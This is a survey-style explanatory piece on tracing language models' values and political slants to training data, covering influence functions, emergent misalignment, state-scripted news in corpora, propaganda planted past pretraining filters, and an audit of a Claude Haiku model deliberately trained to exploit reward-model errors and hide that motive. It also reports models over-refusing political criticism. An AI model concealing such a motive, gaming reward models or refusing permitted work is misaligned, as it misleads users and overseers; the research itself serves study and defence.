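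In *Where Do LLM Values Come From?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels (2026) made similar forecasts for values. They tested Olmo 3 7B after each stage of post-training with 43,960 questions, each setting two of 265 values against each other. Values related to safety rose when the model learned from example answers and fell during preference comparison.

To forecast the second change, they subtracted the model's activations on rejected answers from those on preferred ones, then measured how far the average difference pointed in the direction associated with each value. According to *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, a workshop abstract of the same research, the predicted and actual changes had a rank correlation of 0.74.

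That result is less impressive than it sounds because most of the change came from the model refusing less. In this test, a model often shows a value such as respect for intellectual property by refusing a request, so forecasting the fall in refusals would put many of the 265 values in roughly the right order. Sun and colleagues rewrote the test to avoid refusals, but many values still moved together. They call their overall results "somewhat inconclusive".

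### When training for one value changes others

Training a model to be kind may also make it less honest. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, cite a study in which training for empathy made models more likely to promote conspiracy theories. They measured such side effects for 66 values drawn from Claude's constitution.

They trained four base models on one value at a time, using preference pairs in some runs and example answers in others. They then tested each trained model on 11,188 scenarios in which two values conflicted. If a is the original model's score on some other value, from 0 to 1, and a′ is its score after training, the effect G is:

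- (a′ − a) ÷ (1 − a) if the score rose
- (a′ − a) ÷ a if it fell

If training for kindness lowers the honesty score from 0.6 to 0.3, for example, G is −0.3 ÷ 0.6 = −0.5, so the model has lost half its original score. A rise from 0.6 to 0.8 gives +0.5, because it closes half the remaining gap to 1.

To predict, before training, how training for one value would affect others, Liu and colleagues had the base model write answers supporting and opposing each value. They subtracted the average activations for the opposing answers from those for the supporting ones to get a direction for each value. If two values had similar directions, they predicted that training for one would strengthen the other.

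The best forecasts based on activations had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the measured effects, leaving most of the variation unexplained. Comparing written descriptions of the values gave 0.05, barely better than chance. No method based on similarity could exceed about 0.89, because similarity is the same in both directions, while training for kindness may affect honesty more than training for honesty affects kindness.

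This method needs a list of the intended values and a model, but not the training dataset, so a developer could use it to check a draft constitution. Liu and colleagues also trained 64 models on sets of six values each. When the activations for the six values were more alike, the trained model kept to its values better after someone inserted into the conversation a reply that violated them. Similarity between the values' written descriptions did not reliably predict this. A reader of a published constitution may therefore be unable to tell which of its values will reinforce one another.

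### How influence functions trace a trait to examples

The standard tools for working backward are influence functions, which come from statistics. They estimate how a trained model's behavior would change if one training example counted slightly more or less. For an example z, the influence is:

I(z) = −∇φ(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Here θ stands for the model's weights, φ is a number that measures the behavior, such as how harmful the model's answers are, and L is the model's error on the example. ∇ marks a gradient, a list of how fast a quantity changes with each weight.

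The formula is easiest to follow from right to left. The gradient of L, with its sign reversed, is the direction in which training on z pushes the weights. H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the error on the whole dataset curves in each direction. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, shrinks the push in directions where it would sharply increase the error on the other examples. Multiplying by the gradient of φ converts the result into a change in behavior.

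Suppose a model has two weights, and raising either by 1 raises φ by 1. The error curves four times as sharply along the first weight as along the second, so the Hessian H has the values 4 and 1. Example A pushes the first weight up by 3, and example B pushes the second up by 2. If we ignore the Hessian, A's influence is 3 and B's is 2. Dividing each push by the matching Hessian value changes A's influence to 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75 and leaves B's at 2 ÷ 1 = 2, so B is more influential.

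The result approximates what would happen if someone changed the example's importance and retrained the model. The approximation assumes that the change is small and that training has reached a minimum of the error, but real training meets these conditions only loosely.

The Hessian is also enormous. It has one entry for every pair of weights, so a model with 7 billion weights would need about 49 quintillion entries. Researchers use approximations, such as EK-FAC, or leave the Hessian out. TracIn, a method explained in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), does the latter. One training step of size η on example z lowers the error on a test example by about

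η × ∇L(z) · ∇L(test)

TracIn adds up these products over several saved versions of the model. This takes less compute, but the saved versions may not represent the whole of training.

Attribution is slow even when an approximate Hessian has already been computed. In *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026), scoring 1,000 examples with influence functions took 1,161 seconds. At that rate, a million examples would take about 13 days. A simple filter, which measures how strongly each example activates a direction associated with the trait, took 57 seconds per 1,000 examples, or about 16 hours per million.

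### Whether attribution finds the right examples

A training example can have a high influence score without any obvious connection to the trait. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) retrained small language models on controlled selections of data to check three versions of the influence-scoring method. The top-ranked examples were relevant on average, but some lacked the property under study.

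Influence functions, the standard method for tracing a model's answer to its training data, can pick up incidental details of that answer. Kowal and colleagues used them to trace a model's violent advice about revenge, which also mentioned identity checks and speech laws. The method pointed to training examples about legal terms, tax relief and cooking. When the researchers replaced the answer in the formula with a direction in the model's activations associated with being "evil", the method pointed to examples about oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

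The strongest test is to remove the examples with the highest scores, retrain the model and see whether the trait weakens. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, did this with emergent misalignment. They trained Olmo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which about 45% of its answers to a broad set of questions were misaligned. They then removed a fifth of the examples in different ways and retrained the model 12 times for each:

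| Examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|
| None | About 45% |
| A random fifth | Almost unchanged |
| The most influential fifth | About 40% |
| The least influential fifth | Almost 55% |
| The fifth a safety classifier rated most harmful | No significant change |

All the advice was bad, but some of it increased misalignment much more than the rest. The attribution scores were also informative across the whole range. Training on only the most influential tenth of the data produced a misalignment rate about 20 percentage points higher than training on a random tenth, while the least influential tenth produced a rate about 20 points lower. This is good evidence that attribution can rank individual training examples by their effect on a broad trait.

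Training examples with high influence scores tended to be more overconfident and more clearly wrong, but selecting examples by those qualities worked less well than selecting them by score. Paulo and colleagues found no convincing explanation for why the worst examples were so harmful.

Sun and colleagues point out another limit of attribution. After training on preference pairs, Olmo 3 began to validate the beliefs of a user who showed signs of psychosis. The pair that attribution ranked highest favored complying over refusing, which fits the change, but the lowest-ranked pair favored refusing. The scores did not explain why the first kind of pair had more effect. The highest-ranked example may also have contributed only slightly more than thousands of others.

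The cause of a behavior may also lie in an earlier training stage than the one an investigator examines. Bhalla and colleagues removed preference pairs that encouraged questionable fan fiction, but preference training still made the model somewhat more inclined to write it. They then found a much larger set of similar examples in the previous stage's data. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) reports a similar pattern for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree with users. Models had largely acquired it by the end of pretraining and training on example answers, and preference training had a smaller and less consistent effect. Someone with only the preference data could therefore search it thoroughly and still miss the main source.

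### Which methods have worked on ordinary data

Attribution is easier on constructed datasets, which usually teach one trait strongly, and one the researcher already knows, than on real post-training data, which teaches many things at once. The best evidence that it works on real data comes from Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, which studied OLMo 2 7B, an earlier model in the Olmo series. While training on preference comparisons, the model had learned to comply with certain harmful requests that it used to refuse. The researchers used the model's activations to identify the training examples responsible, and retraining without those examples significantly reduced the behavior.

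Kowal and colleagues also tested their methods on a public collection of conversations written by volunteers, of which 2–3% were toxic. Training on the English part raised a model's "evil" score, on a scale from 0 to 100, from about 0.5 to 2.3. When they trained on only the 5% of the data that the simple filter rated safest, the score reached only 0.8, and the model followed instructions as well as one trained on everything. These differences are small, but nobody had designed the data to produce the trait.

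| Study | Ordinary training data | Constructed or specially selected data |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | None at full scale | Hidden preferences, harmless instructions, code |
| Bhalla and colleagues | Olmo 3's preference data | Traits added to 5% of the data |
| Sun and colleagues | Olmo 3's post-training data | Bad advice, buggy code |
| Liu and colleagues | None | One dataset per value |
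| Paulo and colleagues | None | Bad advice |
| Kowal and colleagues | Volunteers' conversations | Bad advice, faulty code and mathematics |
| Goodfire | OLMo 2's preference data | None |

The evidence from ordinary data mostly concerns refusals and harmful answers in the post-training of open models. Pretraining is harder to study because of its size. Sindlinger and colleagues used at most 5.6 billion tokens, about a thousandth of Olmo 3's training data. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) uses less compute by searching for pretraining documents that activate features linked to misalignment. This search can find suspicious documents, but an investigator would still have to train a model on them to learn their effect.

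### Why the data has to be read through a model

The effect of training on a dataset depends on how the model already behaves. Sun and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on a public set of preference pairs in which the preferred answers were safer than the rejected ones. Their method predicted that the model would become safer, and a person reading the pairs would probably have predicted the same. The model became less safe, because even the preferred answers were much less safe than the ones Olmo 3 would have given without the training. An investigator could have noticed the problem by asking the model the same questions before training, but not by studying the pairs alone.

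The most influential examples also differ between models. Paulo and colleagues calculated influence scores for the same bad advice in several models. Scores from different training runs of one model had a correlation of 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, the correlation was mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for advice about cars and sometimes negative for advice about careers and education. Removing examples according to another model's scores usually changed Olmo 3's behavior less than removing them according to its own scores.

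The stronger methods therefore require both the data and more access to the model than the ability to chat with it. Simulated training requires access to activations, which Wang and colleagues note is unavailable for proprietary models. Influence functions require gradients, which an outsider can calculate only with the weights. To forecast the effect of one training stage, an investigator also needs the version of the model from just before that stage. If a company published all its training data but kept its models private, the public could not run these analyses on them.

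People who have only the training data can still predict some changes in a model's values. Sun and colleagues also tried text embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as a list of numbers and don't require access to the model under study. On datasets of example answers, embeddings predicted changes in values better than activations did. They failed on a set of buggy code, where little in the text suggested that safety-related values would fall, while activations predicted the changes moderately well. As described earlier, a strong language model can also predict some side effects that experts miss.

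Another option is to use an open model as a stand-in. Liu and colleagues found that different models represent the relationships between values in similar ways, with an average correlation of 0.84. A stand-in may therefore be good enough to predict that training for one value will strengthen another. It is less reliable for finding the examples responsible for a trait, as the comparison of influence scores shows. An unrelated stand-in could miss subliminal learning entirely, because that effect mostly depends on a shared base model.

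An investigator who has the right model may not need all of the data. Sun and colleagues got similar forecasts from 1% of a dataset, so a random sample can be enough to detect a slant that runs through the whole dataset. A sample would be much less useful for detecting a rare slant. If 0.1% of 100,000 preference pairs reward flattery, a 1% sample would include about one of those 100 pairs.

Olmo 3's full release made many of these tests possible. Ai2, the institute that developed it, quotes Goodfire's researchers as saying they "didn't have to guess" which parts of training caused an effect, because they could change one part and compare the result with the official model. For most commercial models, only the developer can do this.

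This weakens the claim that training data can replace examination of the model. The most informative ways of reading the data rely partly on examining the model's internals, and researchers judge their accuracy by training a model and testing its behavior. But the data still provides information that the finished model can't. Bhalla and colleagues could identify the pairs that weakened refusals and change the training before running it, while an auditor with only the finished model could have measured the weakness but not found those pairs.

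## Tracing political slants to their sources in training data

Two studies began with a political slant in models' answers and looked for its source in training data that anyone can read. Waight and colleagues linked favorable answers about China's government to state-scripted news. Ceron and colleagues compared the left-leaning policy answers of three open models with the political content of their training data. Together the studies make the best case for data transparency, although the study on China has much better evidence of cause and effect.

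### State-scripted news in a public corpus

The Publicity Department of China's Communist Party sends newspapers scripts to print. Waight and colleagues started with about 530,000 newspaper articles that earlier research had identified as following such scripts. They added nearly 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's ideas and carries officially approved news. They call all this text "state-coordinated media".

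The researchers then searched for text from state-coordinated articles in CulturaX, a public training dataset built from web crawls, which contains about 189 million Chinese documents. They counted a document as a match if it shared enough five-word sequences with one of the articles. To check the cutoff, two research assistants read a sample of pairs. Among pairs just above the cutoff, one assistant saw signs of copying in 86% and the other in 95%.

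More than 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese part of CulturaX, matched state-coordinated text, about 41 times the number of pages from Chinese Wikipedia. The comparison is uneven because it counts copies of state text anywhere on the web but only Wikipedia's own pages. When the researchers searched for copied Wikipedia text in the same way, state-coordinated text still had 12 times as many matches.

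The share was much higher among documents that mentioned particular leaders or political institutions, where between 3% and 24% matched. Documents about soccer or the weather matched at roughly the overall rate. The average for the whole corpus alone would not have shown this difference.

Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news websites. In the rest, the state's text was often a passage within a longer page. A developer who blocked every known government and news site would have kept most of the state's text, and a published list of the largest sources would not have revealed it. The researchers could find it only because they had the documents themselves and a collection of state articles to compare them with.

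### From the corpus to commercial models

OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training data, so Waight and colleagues tested whether the companies' models had learned from state-coordinated text by prompting them with pieces of it. They chose 1,000 twenty-word phrases that best distinguished that text from other Chinese web text, gave each model the first ten words of a phrase, and checked whether it reproduced the rest almost exactly. Five models did so for between 3% and nearly 10% of the phrases, at least as often as for phrases typical of ordinary Chinese web text.

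The researchers estimated that the state phrases were less predictable than the ordinary ones, so the models probably didn't just guess the endings, even though official language is repetitive. Models also memorize only a small part of their training data, so even a rate of 3% suggests that they had seen a good deal of this text. The test can't show which websites the text came from or how much of it the companies used.

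To test how such text affects a model, the researchers further pretrained separate copies of Llama 2 13B, an open model with very little Chinese in its training data, on three sets of documents. The sets were scripted news, unscripted news from state-controlled media on similar topics and dates, and general Chinese web text with the matching documents removed. Each copy then received the same training in following English instructions. A language model compared each copy's answers to 144 prompts about China with those of a version that had not been trained on the Chinese documents.

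If the documents had no effect, each version would give the more favorable answer about half the time. The model retrained on only 6,400 scripted articles gave the answer more favorable to the government nearly 80% of the time. This figure measures how often its answers were more favorable, not by how much. The difference could be large, as in the answers about whether China is an autocracy.

The other two sets of documents, even the general web text, also made the answers more favorable, though less so. Chinese text may be more favorable to China in general, or the state may have shaped the web text too in ways the search couldn't detect, for example by censoring criticism. The gap between scripted and unscripted news is better evidence that scripting matters, because the two sets covered similar events.

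The experiment probably overstates the effect on a commercial model. Llama 2 received the scripted articles in concentrated form near the end of its training, when text tends to influence a model more. A commercial developer would mix such articles with a huge amount of other text. Nobody outside the companies has removed the state's text from a commercial model's data and retrained the model, so the size of that text's effect on a commercial model is unknown.

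### What the models' answers added

The retrained Llama models favored the government most when the prompt was in Chinese. The effect also appeared in Japanese and, to a lesser extent, Korean, which share some written characters or word pieces with Chinese. If commercial models learned from the same kind of text, they should also favor the government more in Chinese than in English.

Waight and colleagues tested this prediction with a behavioral audit. They asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in both languages and translated the answers so that nine research assistants could compare each pair without knowing the language of the original prompts. For questions about China, the assistants picked the answer to the Chinese prompt as more favorable 75.3% of the time. For questions about other subjects, they did so 52.8% of the time, which is close to chance, so GPT-3.5 was not simply more positive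 about everything in Chinese.

The researchers extended the audit to more models, using language models as judges. The answer to the Chinese prompt was more favorable in 68.8% of comparisons for Claude 3 Sonnet, 88.2% for the larger Claude 3 Opus, 72.6% for GPT-3.5 and 84.0% for GPT-4o. Several models were also more favorable to Russia and North Korea in Chinese, but there was no clear pattern for Britain or the United States. The gap on China remained when the researchers used real questions about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party from ChatGPT users' conversations and Chinese question-and-answer sites.

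Their last study covered 37 other countries, each home to at least 70% of the people who speak its main language, so most text in that language probably comes from that country's media. The less press freedom a country had, the more the models' answers in its language tended to favor its government, compared with their answers in English. For countries with the most press freedom, there was little difference, or the answers in English were more favorable. Answers about the United States and China in the same languages did not show this trend, so the models weren't just more positive in languages from countries with little press freedom.

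For China, the researchers have evidence for each step: the state's text is in a public corpus, commercial models can complete phrases from it, training on it changes a model's answers, and commercial models' answers differ between languages in the expected way. For the other 37 countries, they have evidence only of the difference between languages. Countries with little press freedom may differ from freer ones in other ways that affect what people write online. The evidence from China makes state control a more plausible explanation for the wider pattern, but it doesn't establish the cause in each country.

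Every stage of the argument after the corpus search depended on the behavioral results, since the 1.64% figure alone describes only a dataset. The corpus search and the retraining were also needed, because a reader could otherwise easily have attributed the language gap to culture or to the companies' wish to please Chinese users.

### Repeating the audits on newer models

Most of the audits in the paper date from between November 2023 and September 2024, and the 37-country study from early 2025, which makes them old by the standards of AI. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* explains that peer review took almost a year and a half, by which time the companies had essentially retired the models. The researchers therefore repeated the work on models that were current when the paper appeared in May 2026.

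*Model Audit*, a page on the study's companion website, covers nine models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3. All nine gave more favorable answers about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. *Cross-National Audit* reports that the relationship with press freedom also held for the newer models.

The new audits leave out questions that a model refused to answer in either language, whereas the original audits treated a refusal like any other answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 23.8% of the prompts in the Chinese–English comparison, and DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 22.5%. If a model refuses to discuss some leaders more readily than others, its refusals may be part of its slant, but the new audits' results exclude them.

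DeepSeek V4 Pro also shows that comparing a model's answers across languages can understate its slant. Its Chinese answer about China was more favorable than its English one only 59% of the time, because its English answers are strongly favorable too. *Cross-Model Audit* therefore compared the models with one another in the same language. DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favorable to China in both languages, with about 40 times the average model's odds of giving the more favorable answer.

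The researchers also repeated the phrase-completion test, and *Memorization Evidence* reports that newer and larger models complete more of the state's phrases than older ones did. Part of the increase may come from a change in method, because only the newer models received an instruction to continue the text without comment. Still, the newer models' ability to complete the phrases suggests that companies haven't filtered this text out.

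### A similar slant that may have a different source

A model may be reluctant to criticize a government for reasons that have little to do with state media. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, describes tests in which Meta's independent Oversight Board asked ten commercial models to write political criticism about five countries with restrictive speech laws and five freer ones. On average, the models refused 34% of requests about the restrictive countries and 14% of those about the freer ones.

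Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi Jinping but wrote all five about Donald Trump, while Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of the requests for political material.

Gemini 3 Pro refused most requests for flyers about the kings of Thailand and Cambodia, and its reasoning in nearly every refusal mentioned criminal restrictions or laws against insulting the monarch. The board ran its tests from Australia, where those laws don't apply. This suggests the model had learned to avoid illegal content and applied that rule too broadly, though a model's written reasoning doesn't always reveal why it acted.

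In a simple audit, this slant would look much like the one Waight and colleagues found, because both make a model's answers less critical of restrictive governments. But removing state-scripted news from the pretraining data might not reduce the refusals. An investigator would want to start with the post-training examples that taught the model what to refuse, and most companies keep those private.

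### Political content in English-language corpora

Earlier audits had found that language models tend to give left-leaning answers. Ceron and colleagues wanted to know whether the models' training data leaned the same way. They chose three open models with little or no shared training data: Olmo 3 7B, Falcon2 11B and Pythia 12B.

The researchers drew random samples from each model's training data, excluding code and mathematics. Two language models, Qwen3.5 27B and Gemma 4 31B, then labeled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. If only one model labeled a document as slanted, the researchers used that label, and if the two models gave opposite slants, they used Gemma's. The labeling instructions defined left and right in American terms. For instance, "death tax" was a sign of right-leaning text and "estate tax" of left-leaning text.

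| Training data | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, pretraining (Dolma 3) | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Olmo 3, midtraining (Dolmino 3) | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| Falcon2, pretraining (RefinedWeb) | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| Pythia, pretraining (the Pile) | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Olmo 3, example answers | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
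| Olmo 3, preference pairs | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

Left-leaning documents were more common in every dataset. Post-training data contained less political text than pretraining data, but its political text was more one-sided.

These counts depend on how well the two models label documents. On 2,923 American news articles that people had labeled, the models identified 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones, so the true imbalance may be larger. They also mistook 14% of the neutral articles for political ones. Such mistakes matter more in a training corpus, where about 95% of documents are neutral. If the models mislabeled only 2% of the neutral documents in Dolma 3, those documents would make up nearly a third of the ones they counted as political. The study doesn't show whether the models would label more of them left-leaning or right-leaning.

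Ceron and colleagues also checked the imbalance by looking at which news outlets the documents came from. Among documents from 94 popular American outlets, between 80% and 86% came from left-leaning ones. But 74 of the 94 outlets (79%) lean left by the study's own measure, so much of the imbalance was already in the list of outlets, and this check adds less support than it appears to.

### Scoring a corpus and a model in the same way

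Ceron and colleagues compared models' answers with their training data on eight policy issues, including environmental protection, migration, and law and order, because a count of left-leaning documents doesn't show whether the two favor the same policies. They tested the models with the 239 statements described at the start, each in 72 versions, and had GPT-5.4 mini record whether each political document in the data supported or opposed each policy.

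If S is the number of documents that support a policy and O the number that oppose it, the corpus's stance is:

stance = (S − O) ÷ (S + O)

In the sample from the Pile, 1,061 documents supported more environmental protection and 313 opposed it. The stance is the difference between these counts divided by their sum, (1,061 − 313) ÷ (1,061 + 313), or about 0.54. For free-market economic policy, 611 documents supported it and 1,680 opposed it, which gives a stance of −0.47.

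The score measures how one-sided a corpus is on a policy, but not how many of its documents discuss that policy. Three documents in favor and one against give 0.5, and so do 3,000 in favor and 1,000 against.

All the datasets leaned the same way on all eight policies, and the models mostly did too. The correlation between each model's eight stances and those of its data averaged 0.88. It was highest, at 0.96, between Olmo 3's example answers and the version of the model that had just been trained on them.

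Olmo 3 already leaned in the same direction before post-training, when its stances correlated at about 0.9 with its pretraining and midtraining data. Ceron and colleagues therefore suggest that pretraining largely establishes the match between data and model. The example answers used in post-training took a stronger stance than the pretraining data on five of the eight policies, but training on them raised the correlation only modestly.

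### What a correlation of 0.88 can show

Ceron and colleagues call the average of 0.88 an association, not proof that these models got their politics from their data. Although the figure is high, there are reasons to be even more cautious than they are.

The average combines seven pairs of models and datasets, but five of those pairs come from different stages of Olmo 3. Each correlation uses only eight points, one per policy, so the estimates are very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for Falcon2 runs from 0.46 to 0.98. Pythia often failed to give a valid answer, and its correlation of 0.66 has an interval from −0.09 to 0.93, so the true correlation may be zero.

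The pretraining corpora are also very similar to one another. Their stances have an average correlation of 0.96, and for RefinedWeb and the Pile it is 0.997. When two corpora are that similar, a model whose stances follow one must also follow the other. Falcon2's correlation with its own corpus, RefinedWeb, is 0.88. The rules of correlation then limit its correlation with the Pile to the range

0.88 × 0.997 ± √((1 − 0.88²) × (1 − 0.997²))

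which runs from about 0.84 to 0.91. The Pile was not part of Falcon2's training data, but it predicts Falcon2's stances about as well as RefinedWeb does. The correlation can't show that a model's stances came from its own data and not from something all these corpora have in common.

The choice of policies also makes a high correlation easy to get. The left generally supports four of the eight policies and opposes the other four. Suppose a model took the left-leaning side on every policy with equal strength, ignoring all differences between left-leaning causes. Based on the published counts for the Pile, its stances would still have a correlation of about 0.90 with that corpus. The correlation of 0.88 is therefore mainly evidence that the data and the models both lean left.

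There is some evidence of a closer match, since most of the datasets and most of the models take their weakest stance on law and order. But a match on one policy is weak evidence. Evidence that the data caused the models' stances would require changing the data and training the model again, as Waight and colleagues did with Llama 2.

### Slants that developers may not have chosen

Even without proof of its effect, the imbalance in the data is the best available evidence of a large-scale, unexamined default. The pretraining corpora all lean left, although different organizations built them from different collections of text and with different filters. Ceron and colleagues found that the strength of the slant on some policies varied between corpora, but its direction did not. Nothing in the study suggests that anyone selected documents for their politics. The slant could come from what people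 publish in English on the web, or from filtering habits that developers share.

Post-training data is different because developers write or choose it for a purpose, but its political slant may still be a by-product. Some topics in Olmo 3's example answers have typical words such as "stereotypes", "inclusive" and "respectful". Some of these answers may teach the assistant to turn down demeaning requests, and a classifier could reasonably count them as support for minority rights. The developers would then have chosen to teach respect without choosing a political position. The study did not test this explanation, but anyone can, because the examples are public.

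A left-leaning corpus isn't necessarily flawed. Whether a document counts as neutral depends on where the political center is, and the center in the United States is not the center everywhere. Ceron and colleagues want developers to document what their training data contains, so that people can trace a model's behavior to it. They don't argue for equal numbers of left-leaning and right-leaning documents, and they point out that giving every opinion equal room would mean including defenses of Nazism.

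The slant toward China's government has a clearer source, because officials wrote the scripts. But Good Authority reports no evidence that governments were deliberately trying to influence language models. So as far as anyone has shown, this slant is also an unexamined default.

### Propaganda written for models

Governments and companies now have a reason to write text meant to end up in training data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how much planted text could get through a developer's filters in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. They considered text that people can add to websites they don't own, and simulated the process without altering any real site.

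If a propagandist tried to plant text on every page in a large web crawl, about 0.13% of the crawled documents would end up in the final corpus with the planted text included. For comparison, Wikipedia makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3. The estimate uses Dolma 3's filters, and other developers' filters might catch more or less. It may also be too high, because some websites have defenses that the researchers couldn't see.

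Graf and colleagues pretrained small language models on web text with planted claims favoring one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They measured how often each model assigned a higher probability to a statement favoring the promoted company than to the same statement with the names swapped. For the largest model, with 1.3 billion weights, this rate rose from 52.5% to 71.5% when planted text made up 0.1% of the training data.

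Ordinary post-training removed most of the effect. After training on clean example answers, the same model favored the promoted company 54.0% of the time, compared with 51.3% for a model that had never seen the planted text. The smallest model kept about 40% of the original shift, while the two largest kept less than 15%. This is reassuring, but the experiment tested only preferences between companies, in models far smaller than commercial ones. The state-scripted articles still affected Llama 2 after it was trained to follow instructions, although its training data contained a much higher concentration of slanted text.

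A slant planted in this way would be an ideology imposed without the developer's knowledge, so the developer could honestly deny intending it. An auditor who found the slant in the model's answers would have no reason to suspect an outsider, but someone who could search the corpus might notice the same claims repeated on unrelated websites.

However, openness may also help propagandists. Developers such as the Allen Institute for AI publish their sources and filtering tools, which someone could use to prepare text that passes the filters. Graf and colleagues say nobody has yet established how much this helps. They suggest that developers treat text from outside contributors separately from the rest of a page, because current filters mostly judge whole documents and can let through a planted passage on an otherwise good page.

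Models for less widely used languages are probably the most exposed, since less text can make up a large share of what is available. Waight and colleagues likewise expect powerful institutions to have the most influence where a language is scarce in training data and used mainly in one country.

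## Auditing the same model with and without its training data

The studies of political slant used both the models' answers and a searchable corpus, so they can't show how much an investigator would have learned from only one of them. To measure that, researchers have to audit the same model repeatedly and change only whether the auditor can search its training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues came closest to this comparison in an experiment they ran to test their natural language autoencoder, the tool that describes a model's activations in words.

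### The test model and its auditor

The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had deliberately given a hidden motive. It aimed to do whatever it believed would score highly with reward models, which grade answers during reinforcement learning, even when those scores are mistaken.

Researchers had implanted this motive in two stages. The target's pretraining corpus included synthetic documents about an invented paper attributed to the University of Oxford. The paper listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly shared, such as a liking for recipes with chocolate and a dislike of advice to see a doctor. The researchers then used example answers and reinforcement learning to teach the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to hide that it was doing so. A user would have seen only seemingly unrelated quirks.

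The auditor was an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose because it lacked knowledge of the earlier research on this test model. The agent could always prompt the target. In some runs it could also search training data, or interpret the target's activations with a sparse autoencoder or a natural language autoencoder. The researchers had trained both autoencoders on general text that did not include the invented documents. The agent had to identify the root cause of the target's behavior and list as many of the resulting quirks as possible.

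Claude Opus 4.6 graded the agent's reports. To win, the agent had to show that the target knew its quirks exploited documented errors in reward models, not just notice a quirk such as the chocolate. It could show this knowledge by naming the Oxford paper, finding training documents about the errors, or finding activations in which the target represented its own behavior as an example of them.

### Results with no data, some data and all of it

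| Data the agent could search | Result without the natural language autoencoder | What the autoencoder added |
|---|---|---|
| None | Won less than 3% of the time | Raised the win rate to 12–15% |
| Pretraining corpus only | Search alone did well | No benefit |
| Pretraining and post-training data | Did worse than with the pretraining corpus only | Raised the win rate |

The percentages come from Anthropic's summary of the work. The sparse autoencoder didn't reliably help in any of the three conditions. It revealed individual quirks, such as a component for chocolate in recipes, but not the idea that connected them.

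In a typical successful audit without the training data, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate in the answer, and ran the natural language autoencoder on that answer. Some of the resulting descriptions referred to the behavior as an instance of "known reward model biases" or something similar.

Earlier agents auditing this target depended on its training data. Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (July 2025) reported that a single agent won 13% of the time, and that pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Searching the data and reading the model's internals were both key to winning. These rates aren't directly comparable with the 2026 ones because the auditor and its software were different. The 2025 agents could succeed with a sparse autoencoder trained on the target's own data, but failed with one trained on text without the invented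 documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore worried that the sparse autoencoder had mostly been a complicated way of searching the training data.

When the 2026 agent had only the pretraining corpus to search, it often tried a phrase like "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost immediately. Reading activations was then close to a distraction. When the agent also had the post-training data, it searched mainly there, apparently because it assumed that misalignment starts in post-training. The larger collection still contained every document that had revealed the answer, so the agent did worse only because of where it looked. Bhalla and colleagues likewise first looked one stage too late for the source of Olmo 3's fan fiction. Searching each training stage separately would be an easy precaution.

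The pretraining search was also unusually easy because the corpus contained documents that nearly stated the model's motive. A real corpus is unlikely to include a paper describing the hidden aim of the model trained on it. Anthropic points out that the data responsible for a real model's misalignment might be extremely rare, or that the misalignment might not come from any specific data.

### How much the no-data result proves

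The experiment used one test model, and Anthropic calls the exercise a "toy model" of misalignment. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that testing tools on models trained in only one way can create false confidence in tools that fail on harder targets. The Haiku target had learned about reward-model errors from synthetic documents, and models trained that way were easier to audit in AuditBench. However, the target was also later trained to act on the errors.

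An auditor with "no data" still needed the target's weights, because the natural language autoencoder started as a copy of the target. Outsiders rarely have those weights for a commercial model. The copy had also learned about the Oxford paper before it began describing activations. When the target wrote a recipe with chocolate, the copy may have recognized the pattern and supplied the phrase about reward models from its own memory. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the tool could in principle make inferences beyond what an activation contains. Even then, the description would be evidence that the target had this knowledge, because the two began as the same model, but weaker evidence that the target was using it when it wrote the recipe.

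The researchers also knew which layer to read. They trained the autoencoder just before the middle of the model, where earlier work on the same target had found a component for reward-model bias. An autoencoder trained on a later layer often described specific quirks but never mentioned reward models. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model wouldn't have this guidance.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also changed the grading rule. They thought the 2025 version gave too little credit to agents that proved the target's knowledge from its internals instead of its training data, so they added a clause that counted this evidence. Two of them graded 22 reports by hand and adjusted the rule until the grader agreed with them, then applied it to every run. The change seems fair, since an agent without data could hardly have met a standard designed around finding documents. Agents with the sparse autoencoder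 could also benefit from the new clause, but they still rarely won. However, a winning report only had to show that the target knew about the errors, which is easier than showing that this knowledge caused its behavior.

The natural language autoencoder did not significantly increase the number of quirks the agent found. It mainly helped the agent connect a quirk it had already seen to reward-model errors. For a user whose assistant avoids recommending doctors, finding that quirk may matter more than learning what it shares with the chocolate quirk.

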